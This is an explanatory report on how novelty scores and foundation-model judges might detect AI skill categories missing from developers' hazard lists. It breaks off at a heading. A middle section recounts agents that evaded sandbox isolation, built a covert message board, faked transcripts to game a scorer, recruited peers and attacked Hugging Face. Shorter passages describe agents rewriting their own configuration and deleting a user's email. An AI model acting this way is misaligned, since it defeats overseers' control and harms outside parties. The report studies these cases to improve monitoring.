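# Detecting unanticipated skill categories with novelty signals and foundation-model judges

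## What is an unanticipated skill category, and why can a fixed hazard list miss it?

An unanticipated skill category is a group of related abilities that an AI system has acquired but that its developers never listed for testing. The problem is sharpest in open-ended learning, where new tasks, environments or behaviors keep appearing during training and there is no fixed final goal. POET, a program that Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is a small example. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that it makes itself. It alters an existing course, keeps the new version if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, trains a walker on it, and also tests walkers from other courses on it. Because the courses aren't set in advance, nobody can list beforehand all the ways of moving that the walkers will learn. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues,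 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, describes newer systems that use a large language model to set the curriculum and keep a growing library of skills.

Safety monitors mostly look for dangers that people have already listed. One proposal is to add two tools from research on exploration. Novelty scores measure how different a behavior is from earlier ones, and models of interestingness are general-purpose AI models that judge whether a task is new and worthwhile. These tools might detect behaviors that no listed danger covers.

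A behavior is what an agent does in one recorded episode or in a set of similar episodes. A skill category groups behaviors that rely on the same ability, such as navigating or deceiving an opponent. A hazard list contains the dangerous skill categories that a developer has named in advance and tests for. An unmatched behavior fits no entry on that list, whether or not it is harmful. A skill category is unanticipated if it is missing from the list, even if researchers have already seen behaviors that belong to it. A monitor that works from the list will miss those behaviors until the category has an entry and a test.

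### What developers list today

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, and crossing either requires certain safeguards. Five more areas have the looser status of research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

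OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. Someone must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI takes to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone must also be able to build or adopt an evaluation that closely follows the potential for that harm. There must be a plausible scenario of that severity, the harm must be newly possible because of frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These seem like reasonable rules for allocating scarce testing effort, but they exclude any ability nobody has thought of, since nobody can describe its causal path or build its test. OpenAI starts from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. If that is right, a short list that experts revise from time to time may be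 good enough. A good part of the case for detecting unlisted categories therefore depends on that belief being wrong.

The list has already changed once. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. By April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the tracked list and split autonomy into three parts. The beta version also included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns", so OpenAI was already concerned about unlisted hazards when it published the first list. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, and it still referred to the same three areas.

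OpenAI wrote a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. This list covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign the July 2025 version of the Code also commit to listing other systemic risks that could stem from their model, beyond the four the Code specifies, by drawing on broad risk types, past incidents and what they know of similar models. The commitment leaves open how a company would find a category it has no name for.

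Anthropic's early policies worked much like OpenAI's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that they defined capability levels and tied each to the mitigations it required. The October 2024 version set thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, makes periodic risk reports with external review central. A written report can cover a hazard that isn't on a fixed list, but only if somebody has noticed it.

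Researchers also build hazard lists into automatic scores. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents write "skills" for themselves, where a skill is a document of reusable instructions (a narrower sense than "skill category"). A model judge, GPT-5-mini, reads each document without running it and marks it from 1 to 5, higher being safer, on six risk surfaces: data and privacy, prompt injection or command hijacking, illegal or offensive content, bias or discrimination, system integrity, and untrusted communication. The safety score is the average of the six marks. A document that taught an agent something harmful outside all six surfaces would get high marks on each and be rated safe. Averaging can also hide a listed hazard, since a document with the worst mark on one surface and full marks on the other five still scores 4.3. The judge is also only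 moderately consistent. When Zhong and colleagues ran it twice on the same documents from three tasks, the two sets of safety averages had a rank correlation of 0.61. They differed by only 0.10 on average, probably because many marks were close to the maximum.

A fixed hazard list can miss a skill in different ways, which need different fixes. If the list has no category for the skill, no test covers it and the list needs a new entry. If the category exists but its tests leave out the behavior in question, the list looks complete, but the tests need to be expanded. Some behaviors appear only when several agents interact, so tests that run one agent at a time cannot reveal them, however well chosen the categories are.

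### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and one known vulnerability, and the agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a piece of hidden data called a "flag". On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, each in its own sandbox with no approved way to reach the others. Within a week, about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

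METR, a research group that evaluates frontier AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research colleague to OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve with the specified vulnerability. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, the package repository they all shared. One agent started leaving messages there as directories in a cache. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this message board. By July 13, about 1,200 had used it to share over 70,000 messages and files.

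The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in. But they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check for the intended vulnerability, and they put a large collective effort into fooling it. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the rest of the group information, sometimes under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to get into the company's servers. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

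Which of this was on OpenAI's list?

| What the agents did | Nearest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded malicious datasets, ran code on Hugging Face's servers, moved through its infrastructure | Cybersecurity (tracked) | Clear |
| Kept up a multi-day operation with no human direction | Long-range autonomy (research) | Partial: the definition concerns one model's ability, and here hundreds of agents shared the work |
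| Faked tool calls in their own transcripts | Undermining safeguards (research) | Good, although the target was an automated scorer |
| Built a message board across sandboxes | Undermining safeguards (research) | Loose: the definition mentions collusion with oversight models, and these were peers |
| Recruited other agents to sacrifice their own runs | None | The 2023 persuasion category came closest, and it concerned people |

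The break-in was plainly "cyber", but the message board is harder to classify. Isolation between agents is a safeguard, and OpenAI's definition of undermining safeguards ends in "etc.", so a generous reader can include the board, and it is hard to say the category was simply missing. But a research category has no thresholds and, by OpenAI's own account, often no rigorous measurements yet. More importantly, the whole episode took place during a cybersecurity evaluation, which was a test for a listed hazard. Its score depended on whether an agent captured a flag, so it could not register a conversation among a thousand agents.

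A test of single agents would not have shown it either. METR judges that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the board's milestones. To learn about the scorer, for instance, agents set automatic trip-wires that activated when an agent submitted its task and sent information back to the board after that agent had stopped running, whereas a lone agent would have had no other agent to send it to.

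This may not have been purely a failure of a fixed list. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring did not then cover all training and inference runs with tools, and even the best list can't help with an unmonitored run. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents involved. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The basic counts are more reliable than the description of the agents as a disciplined collective.

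The behavior was also known before the incident. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but several researchers told METR that the models involved had been making improvised message boards since at least May, two months earlier. The evaluation still wasn't designed to handle it. Noticing odd behavior is a separate step from turning it into a category with a test, and much of the delay here seems to lie between the two.

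OpenAI announced in August that it needed to go beyond the current framework. Its new monitors still work from a list, though a broader one: unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had teams of its strongest models trying to communicate with agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI therefore now has a test for the message board, but it was added after the event, as additions to hazard lists tend to be.

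### Why open-ended training makes a list age faster

ExploitGym had a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way to win, but behavior still appeared that the hazard list did not cover. The argument about open-ended systems is that they would keep producing behavior outside the list.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts directed training with open-ended search. In directed training, the designer writes down an objective, and the system may find an unwelcome way to satisfy it. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag and picks up the same dirt forever. A careful person reading that reward could perhaps predict this. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is much further from what the designer wants. It is a guess about which conditions will foster invention, such as "survive and reproduce",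 and the useful results are by-products. If the search produces agents that themselves learn, those agents also acquire their own incentives, which can stop serving the original one. Hunger, for example, once helped humans survive, but in rich countries it now contributes to more deaths from obesity than there are from starvation. Listing the dangers in advance would require reasoning through all of these layers at once.

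Sheth and colleagues put the point formally, with a definition that they take from Hughes and colleagues (2024). Take an observer who has watched everything the system produced up to time $t$ and then stopped learning, and write $e(t, u)$ for the error to expect when that observer predicts what the system will produce at a later time $u$. The system produces novelty if, for an observer who stops learning at $t$, something harder to predict always comes later:

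$$\text{for all } u > t \text{ there is some } v > u \text{ with } e(t, v) > e(t, u)$$

It is learnable if an observer who watches for longer predicts the future better:

$$e(u, v) < e(t, v) \quad \text{whenever } t < u < v$$

A fixed hazard list is like an observer who stopped learning at $t$, so under this definition it will inevitably become less useful for handling what appears later. The learnability condition is more hopeful because it implies that an observer who keeps updating does better than one who does not.

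Sheth and colleagues then treat safety as a property that a system can lose over time. An output counts as acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows at $t$, stays below a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails when outputs up to some point pass and a later one exceeds the threshold. They conclude that failures are hard to enumerate in advance because the system keeps producing things beyond its design specifications. They add that interacting components can settle into harmful patterns even if each has benign incentives.

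The mathematics does not establish the strong claim that nobody can list the harms in advance. The definition guarantees surprise but not harm, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding failure of alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. A surprising skill may also fit an existing category. A break-in by an unheard-of method, for example, still falls under a broad label like "cybersecurity", but the label does not supply a test for a method that nobody has imagined. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility that open-ended search keeps returning to certain higher-level patterns, and a list built on those would last longer. They look to biology for evidence on whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again, but find no straightforward conclusion.

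The empirical evidence is limited. Sheth and colleagues concede that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used, and their cases come from reports about ordinary autonomous agents. In one, an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. This supports the claim that adaptive systems drift away from the behavior their developers last checked. Whether they drift into new kinds of danger, and how often, remains a matter of argument.

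### New, interesting and dangerous

Only some new behaviors are interesting, and only some of those are dangerous. Every frame of television static is new, but no one learns anything from it. Tierra, a simulated world from 1991, began with one hand-written program that copied itself inside a shared computer memory. Evolution then produced parasites, programs that exploited others to reproduce, and later hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. A list of skills based on the first program would not have included parasitism. This new behavior fascinated biologists and computer scientists, but it threatened nothing outside the simulation.

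The trip-wires on the ExploitGym message board were also new and ingenious, and they served a campaign of cheating that ended in an attack on a real company. The parasites and the trip-wires look much alike if judged only by how different or clever they were. They differ in their effect on outside people and systems, which neither a novelty score nor a model of interestingness measures.

Behavior can also be dangerous without being novel. Deleting email is an ordinary computer task, but Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent that began deleting its user's email after it lost an instruction to ask before acting. The user had no way to stop it remotely.

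## How does a novelty distance decide that a behavior is new?

Novelty scores come from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. "Best" normally means closest to some goal. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search, which drops the goal and copies the candidates whose behavior differs most from what the search has already produced.

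### The score and the archive

Lehman and Stanley tried the method on simulated robots in a maze. Their behavior descriptor was two numbers, the coordinates of the spot where a robot stood when its time ran out. The archive stored the descriptors of earlier robots, mostly ones that had looked new when they first appeared. To score a new robot $x$, the program finds the $k$ descriptors closest to it, among the archive and the current population, and averages the distances:

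$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$. A high score means the robot ended in a part of the maze that few others had reached. Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15 and report that moderate changes made little difference.

A robot entered the archive if its score exceeded a threshold, which started at 3.0. If none of 2,500 consecutive robots entered, the threshold dropped by 5%, and if more than four did, it rose by 20%. Every robot also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. A moving threshold suits a search, which always needs a reachable target. In an alarm, the threshold would keep dropping through a quiet period until fairly ordinary behavior triggered a false alarm.

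The robots had 400 time steps to reach the goal, and both test mazes had dead ends that led close to it. On each maze, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search 40 times, and did the same with goal-directed search, which rewarded robots for ending near the goal, and with random selection. On the easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search succeeded every time, but novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average and goal-directed search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-directed search in 3 and random selection in 4. Goal-directed search kept rewarding robots for getting stuck in the dead ends, while novelty search stopped rewarding them once enough robots had ended there.

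This is good evidence that the score pushes a search into places it would otherwise miss, but much weaker evidence that the score can detect new behaviors. Lehman and Stanley counted solved mazes, and nobody checked whether the high-scoring robots had done anything a person would call new.

### What the descriptor leaves out

Suppose the archive holds four end positions, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (5,5), and $k = 2$. An agent that ends at (4,0) has its nearest neighbors at (1,0) and (0,0), which are 3 and 4 units away, so it scores 3.5. An agent that ends at (0.5,0) is half a unit from both (0,0) and (1,0), so it scores 0.5.

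Now suppose the second agent reached its spot by breaking through a wall, which no agent had done before. It still scores 0.5, because the descriptor contains nothing about walls. With a threshold of 3.0, the program would archive the agent that walked to an empty patch of floor but not the one that broke through the wall.

Adding the number of walls broken to the descriptor as a third number makes the wall-breaker stand out only if the designer gives it enough weight. If a broken wall counts as much as one unit of floor, the wall-breaker is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$ from each of its two neighbors, which is still well below the threshold. If it counts as much as ten units, the score rises to about 10 and the agent stands out. The designer also has to think of wall-breaking beforehand, and could then have put it on the hazard list instead.

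A hand-made descriptor therefore has some of the weakness of a hazard list, though in a milder form. A designer who records the agent's whole path, for instance, would catch it crossing a line that no other agent had crossed, even without having imagined a broken wall. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested descriptors like this on the harder maze. They recorded each robot's position up to 200 times per run, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. But two harmless routes can also differ a lot across 400 numbers. An alarm triggered by such a difference takes up a reviewer's attention, whereas a search that follows it loses only some time.

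They also tested descriptors that carried less information. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots ending in the same square as identical, the search still worked but took about three times as long. It did much worse when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, solving the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats robots at opposite ends of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the goal. Which behaviors a descriptor groups together seems to matter more than how many. The ExploitGym score had the same defect, since a detector using it as a descriptor would have been unable to distinguish an agent that exploited the specified vulnerability from one that worked out the flag some other way.

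In another test, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls so that robots could leave it and enter the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs (goal-directed search solved it in 2), probably because every new position in the empty space counted as novel. Agents with a web browser and a command line work in a much more open setting than a walled maze, and I expect most of their novel behavior to mean as little as a new position outside the maze.

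The 2008 paper uses ordinary distance and the 2011 paper uses squared distance, so a threshold chosen for one won't work for the other. In the example above, squaring the distances changes the two agents' scores from 3.5 and 0.5 to 12.5 and 0.25.

The score also depends on when a behavior appears. Once the agent at (4,0) is in the archive, a second agent ending there has neighbors at distances 0 and 3 and scores 1.5, below the threshold. With $k = 15$, it would take more repeats for the score to fall that far, but adding entries to an archive can never raise a behavior's score. Repeats lower the score whether or not anyone has reviewed the first case. An archive of limited size has the opposite problem, since old behaviors can look new again after the program deletes them. Lehman and Stanley capped theirs at 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and still solved the harder maze in all 40 runs,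 but a search can tolerate rediscovering old behaviors.

### Descriptors that nobody writes by hand

Instead of choosing the descriptor, researchers can let a program learn it. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) presents AURORA, which starts from the raw sensor data that a robot collects during an episode. An encoder compresses these data into a few numbers, which become the descriptor. AURORA alternates between searching for behaviors that are new under the current encoder and retraining the encoder on everything it has found.

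The encoder can be an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) notes that simpler statistical compression, such as principal component analysis, also works. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) briefly describes a follow-up called RUDA, which biases the descriptor toward behaviors that help a robot adapt to new tasks. In principle, someone could bias a descriptor toward differences that matter for safety, but they would again have to guess what those differences are.

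AURORA needs more storage and computation than a hand-made descriptor because it has to keep the raw data for every stored behavior, retrain the encoder from time to time, and then recompute every descriptor in the archive. Each retraining changes the whole descriptor space, so two behaviors that were close together may end up far apart. AURORA limits this disruption by retraining less often as it runs. An alarm would still need a new threshold after each retraining, and a reviewer couldn't compare scores from before and after it.

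It is also unclear whether a learned descriptor would capture the broken wall. An autoencoder is trained to reduce its average reconstruction error, and its encoding has only a few numbers. If one episode in thousands contains a broken wall, leaving the wall out of the encoding barely raises that average. I suspect the encoding would often omit the rare events that a safety monitor is meant to detect, unless those events change the sensor readings a great deal.

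A second option is to take the descriptor from a foundation model. ASAL, an automated search for artificial-life simulations published in 2025, renders a simulation as a picture and passes it through a model such as CLIP. CLIP was trained on captioned images to turn pictures into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that reflect what the pictures show. ASAL can then look for simulations whose embeddings lie far from their nearest neighbors, or for a single simulation whose embeddings keep moving away from its earlier ones. This needs no training on the behaviors, and the embedding space doesn't change unless the model does. However, each picture requires a pass through a large model, and the descriptor inherits any blind spots the model has. A picture of the maze at the end of an episode might show a hole in the wall, but it wouldn't show a password that the agent had read.

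*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) offers one of the more direct tests of whether embedding distances match human judgments of novelty. Three trained annotators read 300 attempts by AI agents at machine-learning competitions and rated how far each departed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). The distance from an attempt's embedding to its nearest predecessor had a rank correlation of 0.64 with these ratings, compared with 0.50 for the average distance to all predecessors. This supports looking at near neighbors rather than at the whole archive. A correlation of 0.64 is useful for ranking attempts, but the distance could still misjudge many individual attempts. The annotators also rated changes of method on well-defined tasks, not danger.

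Random network distillation (RND) does without an archive altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation, such as a game screen, into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ trains on the agent's own observations to reproduce those numbers. The novelty of an observation $x$ is the predictor's squared error:

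$$\|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

The target's output is meaningless and only gives the predictor something to learn. The predictor tends to do well on inputs like those it has trained on and badly on others. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on a mix of zeros and one other digit. The error on unseen images of the other digit fell as the mix included more examples of it. In theory, a good enough predictor could copy the target perfectly on every input, and then nothing would look new, but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor in this test.

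Burda and colleagues then used the error as a reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which hundreds of steps can pass between points. Agents that received no other reward regularly found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They also plotted the error over a single episode and labeled the spikes. The largest came when the agent first picked up a torch, and many smaller ones came when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The plot resembles a log of flags, but it covers only one episode and the labels were added afterwards, so it doesn't show how often important events produce spikes.

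RND takes little compute because it scores a batch of observations in one pass through a network, and it worked with 128 copies of the game running in parallel. Its advantage over older methods is less certain. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that an older bonus, which estimates how often the agent has visited similar states, matched newer ones on the same game. That comparison left out other techniques that had contributed to the RND paper's results, so it mostly suggests that the novelty signal was only partly responsible for them.

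RND has two further drawbacks as an alarm. It scores observations one at a time, so an unusual sequence of familiar screens would get a low score. A high score also comes without an explanation, whereas a distance comes with a list of nearest neighbors that a human or language model reviewer can compare with the new behavior.

### The noisy TV

An agent that earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next may never leave a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues call this the noisy-TV problem. A repeatedly tossed coin would have the same effect.

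Distances have this problem as well. Suppose the descriptor is the brightness of every pixel on a 100-by-100 screen, from 0 to 1, and the screen shows static. The squared difference between two random pixels averages 1/6, so two frames are typically $\sqrt{10{,}000/6} \approx 41$ units apart. Even with a million frames in the archive, the nearest neighbor of the next frame would still be about 40 units away, so the static would look almost as new as it did at the start.

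Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The thing it is predicting is random.
- It lacks necessary information, or is too simple for the problem.
- Training failed to find the best predictor available.

Only the first is novelty. RND removes the second and third, because the target always gives the same output for the same input and the predictor is complex enough to copy it. The coin toss is no longer a problem, since RND doesn't predict what comes next. Static still registers as new at first, because each frame is an input the predictor hasn't trained on. The error should fade only as the predictor learns to copy the target on static in general. Other researchers have measured how much a predictor improves after seeing something, on the grounds that it learns nothing from static. In 2018, Burda and colleagues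 considered these methods too computationally demanding to scale up.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) builds the idea of improvement into its definition of open-endedness. The definition requires novelty, meaning that the expected prediction error, or loss, keeps reaching new highs for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnability, meaning that watching for longer always lowers this loss. Sheth and colleagues borrowed this definition to argue that lists of hazards go out of date.

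Television static fails the novelty condition because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Once an observer has worked out that every pixel is random, the best guess for each is 0.5, and the expected squared error stays at 1/12. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. It can keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

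This works well as a definition but has several problems as a filter for an alarm. The conditions concern an endless sequence of outputs, while an alarm has to judge one episode. To find out whether a strange behavior is learnable, a monitor would need to collect more examples, either by waiting for the behavior to happen again or by provoking it in a sandbox, and then check whether its predictions improved. The conditions also use expected loss, which averages out randomness. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one can only estimate expected loss, for example by running identical copies of the system, and they suggest subtracting an estimate of the randomness that no observer could remove.

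Their learnability condition is also very strict, since every extra observation has to help with every future output. They offer a looser version, in which $\ell(t, v)$ is the loss in a single case, when an observer who stopped learning at $t$ predicts the output at $v$, and $\delta$ is a small probability:

$$P\big(\ell(u, v) \geq \ell(t, v)\big) < \delta \quad \text{whenever } t < u < v$$

A monitor could plausibly test something like this on a finite set of recordings.

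Learnability also depends on the observer, which is a harder problem. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level. An expert can keep learning from its games after the point where an average player no longer can. A monitor that discards whatever it can't learn to predict would therefore discard random noise along with any strategy too sophisticated for it. Encrypted messages between agents, for example, look like noise to anyone without the key. I think this is a serious objection to using learnability as a filter for safety purposes, since some of the behaviors it would remove are among the most worrying.

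Choosing a loss raises the same problem as choosing a descriptor. Hughes and colleagues compare the observer to a research student who ignores a paper's font and attends to its method. An observer whose loss covers only an agent's end position would not count the wall-breaker's behavior as new.

They also make fairly modest claims about how long real systems keep producing novelty. AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion possible tasks, began to level off after about a month of training, and they expect POET to stop once its walkers can handle every terrain it can make. A system that produces endless novelty can still leave things unexplored. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, so training had left some easy parts of the game unexplored.

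### New compared with what?

Novelty search compares a behavior with earlier behaviors from the same search. A monitor could instead compare it with the behavior of other agents or people, and two studies from 2026 suggest that these comparisons can give opposite results.

Bhushan and colleagues ran language-model agents on ten machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Each run allowed up to ten successful attempts. A language model scored the novelty of every attempt twice from 0 to 4, once against the agent's own earlier attempts and once against between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions to the same task. For the human comparison, an embedding search first selected the nearest solutions for the model to read.

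For agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5, novelty against the agent's own past fell during a run, while novelty against human solutions rose. In one run on diseased cassava leaves, the agent began with a conventional approach, and by its fourth attempt it had found one that scored 4, the maximum, for novelty against the human solutions. It spent the rest of the run making small adjustments, and its novelty against its own past dropped to 0. A detector that used the agent's own history would have stopped flagging its behavior just after it found an approach unlike the human ones.

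The GPT-5 agents averaged a novelty score of 1.42 against the human solutions, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal human entries submitted after the competitions ended. Only about 21% of the agents' runs reached medal level, so their novelty didn't usually produce strong results. To see how high the score could go, Bhushan and colleagues also scored solutions written for a different competition with a different type of data, which averaged 2.39. They take the gap as evidence that the agents' novelty was relevant to the task, which seems fair. But the solutions that scored as most novel were for the wrong problem, so an alarm with the same reference set would rank an agent that had merely gone off task above one that had invented a new method.

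Lai, Woemmel and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their human owners configure them, in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). They collected about 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026 and focused on 30,076 regularly active agents. An embedding model turned each post into 3,072 numbers. For each agent and week, they measured how much the agent's posts differed from one another, how far they lay from the five nearest posts by other agents, and how far they lay from the five nearest posts by people on Reddit. The last two measures are Lehman and Stanley's score with $k = 5$, averaged over an agent's posts. The distance is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for two unrelated Reddit posts.

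| Compared with | Moltbook agents | Reddit users | Weekly change for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own posts that week | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.0130 |
| Nearest posts by other agents (for Reddit users, by other users) | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.0024 |
| Nearest Reddit posts | 0.47 | 0.43 | +0.0009 |

Over time, agents became more repetitive, slightly more like one another, and slightly less like Reddit. The last trend is the weakest, and it tracks the calendar date rather than the agent's age. Because Lai and colleagues drew a new Reddit sample each month, some of the movement may come from changes in Reddit itself. They also warn that embedding distance reflects topic, length and phrasing typical of language models, as well as novelty.

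Across all 30,076 agents, an agent's rank for distance from other agents was almost uncorrelated with its rank for distance from Reddit (−0.01). Whether one owner's agent, which wrote about investment, counts as unusual depends almost entirely on the comparison: it was at the 99th percentile for variety within its own posts, the 59th for distance from other agents and the 18th for distance from Reddit.

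The size of the reference set also matters, because a larger set is more likely to contain something close. Lai and colleagues compared agents against 250,000 posts in every week they tracked, so that growth of the platform wouldn't look like a loss of novelty. The second and third rows of the table happen to show the effect of size. Both give the distance between Reddit users and other Reddit users, but it drops from 0.50 to 0.43 in the third row, which uses the full monthly sample.

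The ExploitGym message board shows why the choice of reference set would matter for a safety monitor. The July board might have looked like a repeat of earlier boards when compared with the models' own history, and ordinary when compared with human behavior, since people often leave notes for each other in shared folders. It would have been more likely to stand out against a reference set containing only behaviors that OpenAI's hazard tests already covered. Neither of the 2026 studies uses such a set, and a developer would need recordings of the behaviors each test is supposed to catch to build one.

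## How does a foundation model judge that something is interestingly new?

A novelty distance depends on its descriptor, so whoever chooses the descriptor decides which differences count. A foundation model can instead judge novelty from descriptions in ordinary words. A developer lists what an agent already does well and asks the model whether another task would be new and worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built a training system around this question and called its foundation model a model of interestingness.

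### Why a prompt replaced the formula

OMNI extends an older method that chooses training tasks by learning progress. A program tracks how fast the agent's success rate is changing on each task and assigns more practice where it is changing most, so the agent spends little time on tasks it has mastered or can't yet do. But some learnable tasks are pointless. For example, an agent could keep making progress forever by rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns.

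A novelty formula might filter out such variations, but a search can satisfy a formula in ways nobody wanted. Lehman and Stanley's robots, for example, achieved novelty by leaving the maze and spreading out across the empty space around it. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written measures of interestingness have consistently gone wrong in ways like this.

Zhang and colleagues instead rely on human writing. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, and language models train on huge amounts of that text. The researchers therefore define "interesting" only roughly, as worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and leave the details to the model. They expect this measure to break down too once a system optimizes against it. For instance, if someone trained a task generator to get favorable verdicts, those verdicts might no longer reflect what people find interesting.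 The researchers suggest correcting the model with human ratings as often as necessary. OMNI's main experiments involve little optimization against the model's judgments, because the model judges a fixed list of tasks and the agent earns its rewards by completing them.

### One round of task selection

During training, OMNI regularly tests the agent on every task. It adjusts each success rate $p$ for luck, using the rate $p_{\text{rand}}$ that an agent acting at random achieves:

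$$p_{\text{norm}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{rand}}}{1 - p_{\text{rand}}}$$

It keeps a running average of the result, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a running average of that average, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, which changes more slowly. A gap between them means that the agent's success has changed lately. To favor tasks that the agent has only begun to learn, OMNI passes both averages through a function $f$ that stretches differences between low success rates. Learning progress is the gap that remains:

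$$f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1 - 2p)} \qquad LP = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|$$

Averages of 0.2 and 0.1 give a learning progress of about 0.19, while averages of 0.9 and 0.8 give only 0.015. Learning progress is an absolute value, so a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

OMNI turns these numbers into a sampling weight for each task. Then it brings in the foundation model to sort the tasks:

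1. Take the unsorted task on which the agent succeeds most often and label it interesting.
2. Show the model all the interesting tasks so far, as things the agent does well, and ask for a verdict on every unsorted task.
3. Label the tasks that the model rejects as boring.
4. Repeat until every task has a label.

Suppose the agent is best at "collect wood". That task is labelled interesting without the model judging it, since there is nothing to compare it with. The model then rejects "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood". If the agent's next-best remaining task is "place table", that task is also labelled interesting, and the model reviews the tasks that are left. A task therefore counts as interesting unless the model rejects it.

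Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If "collect wood" and its nine repeats all had the same learning progress, then without this multiplier a tenth of the agent's practice on the group would go to collecting a single piece of wood. With it, that share rises to $1/(1 + 9 \times 0.001)$, or about 99%. A wrong verdict therefore removes a task almost completely, though the agent can still draw it now and then.

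### What the prompts contain
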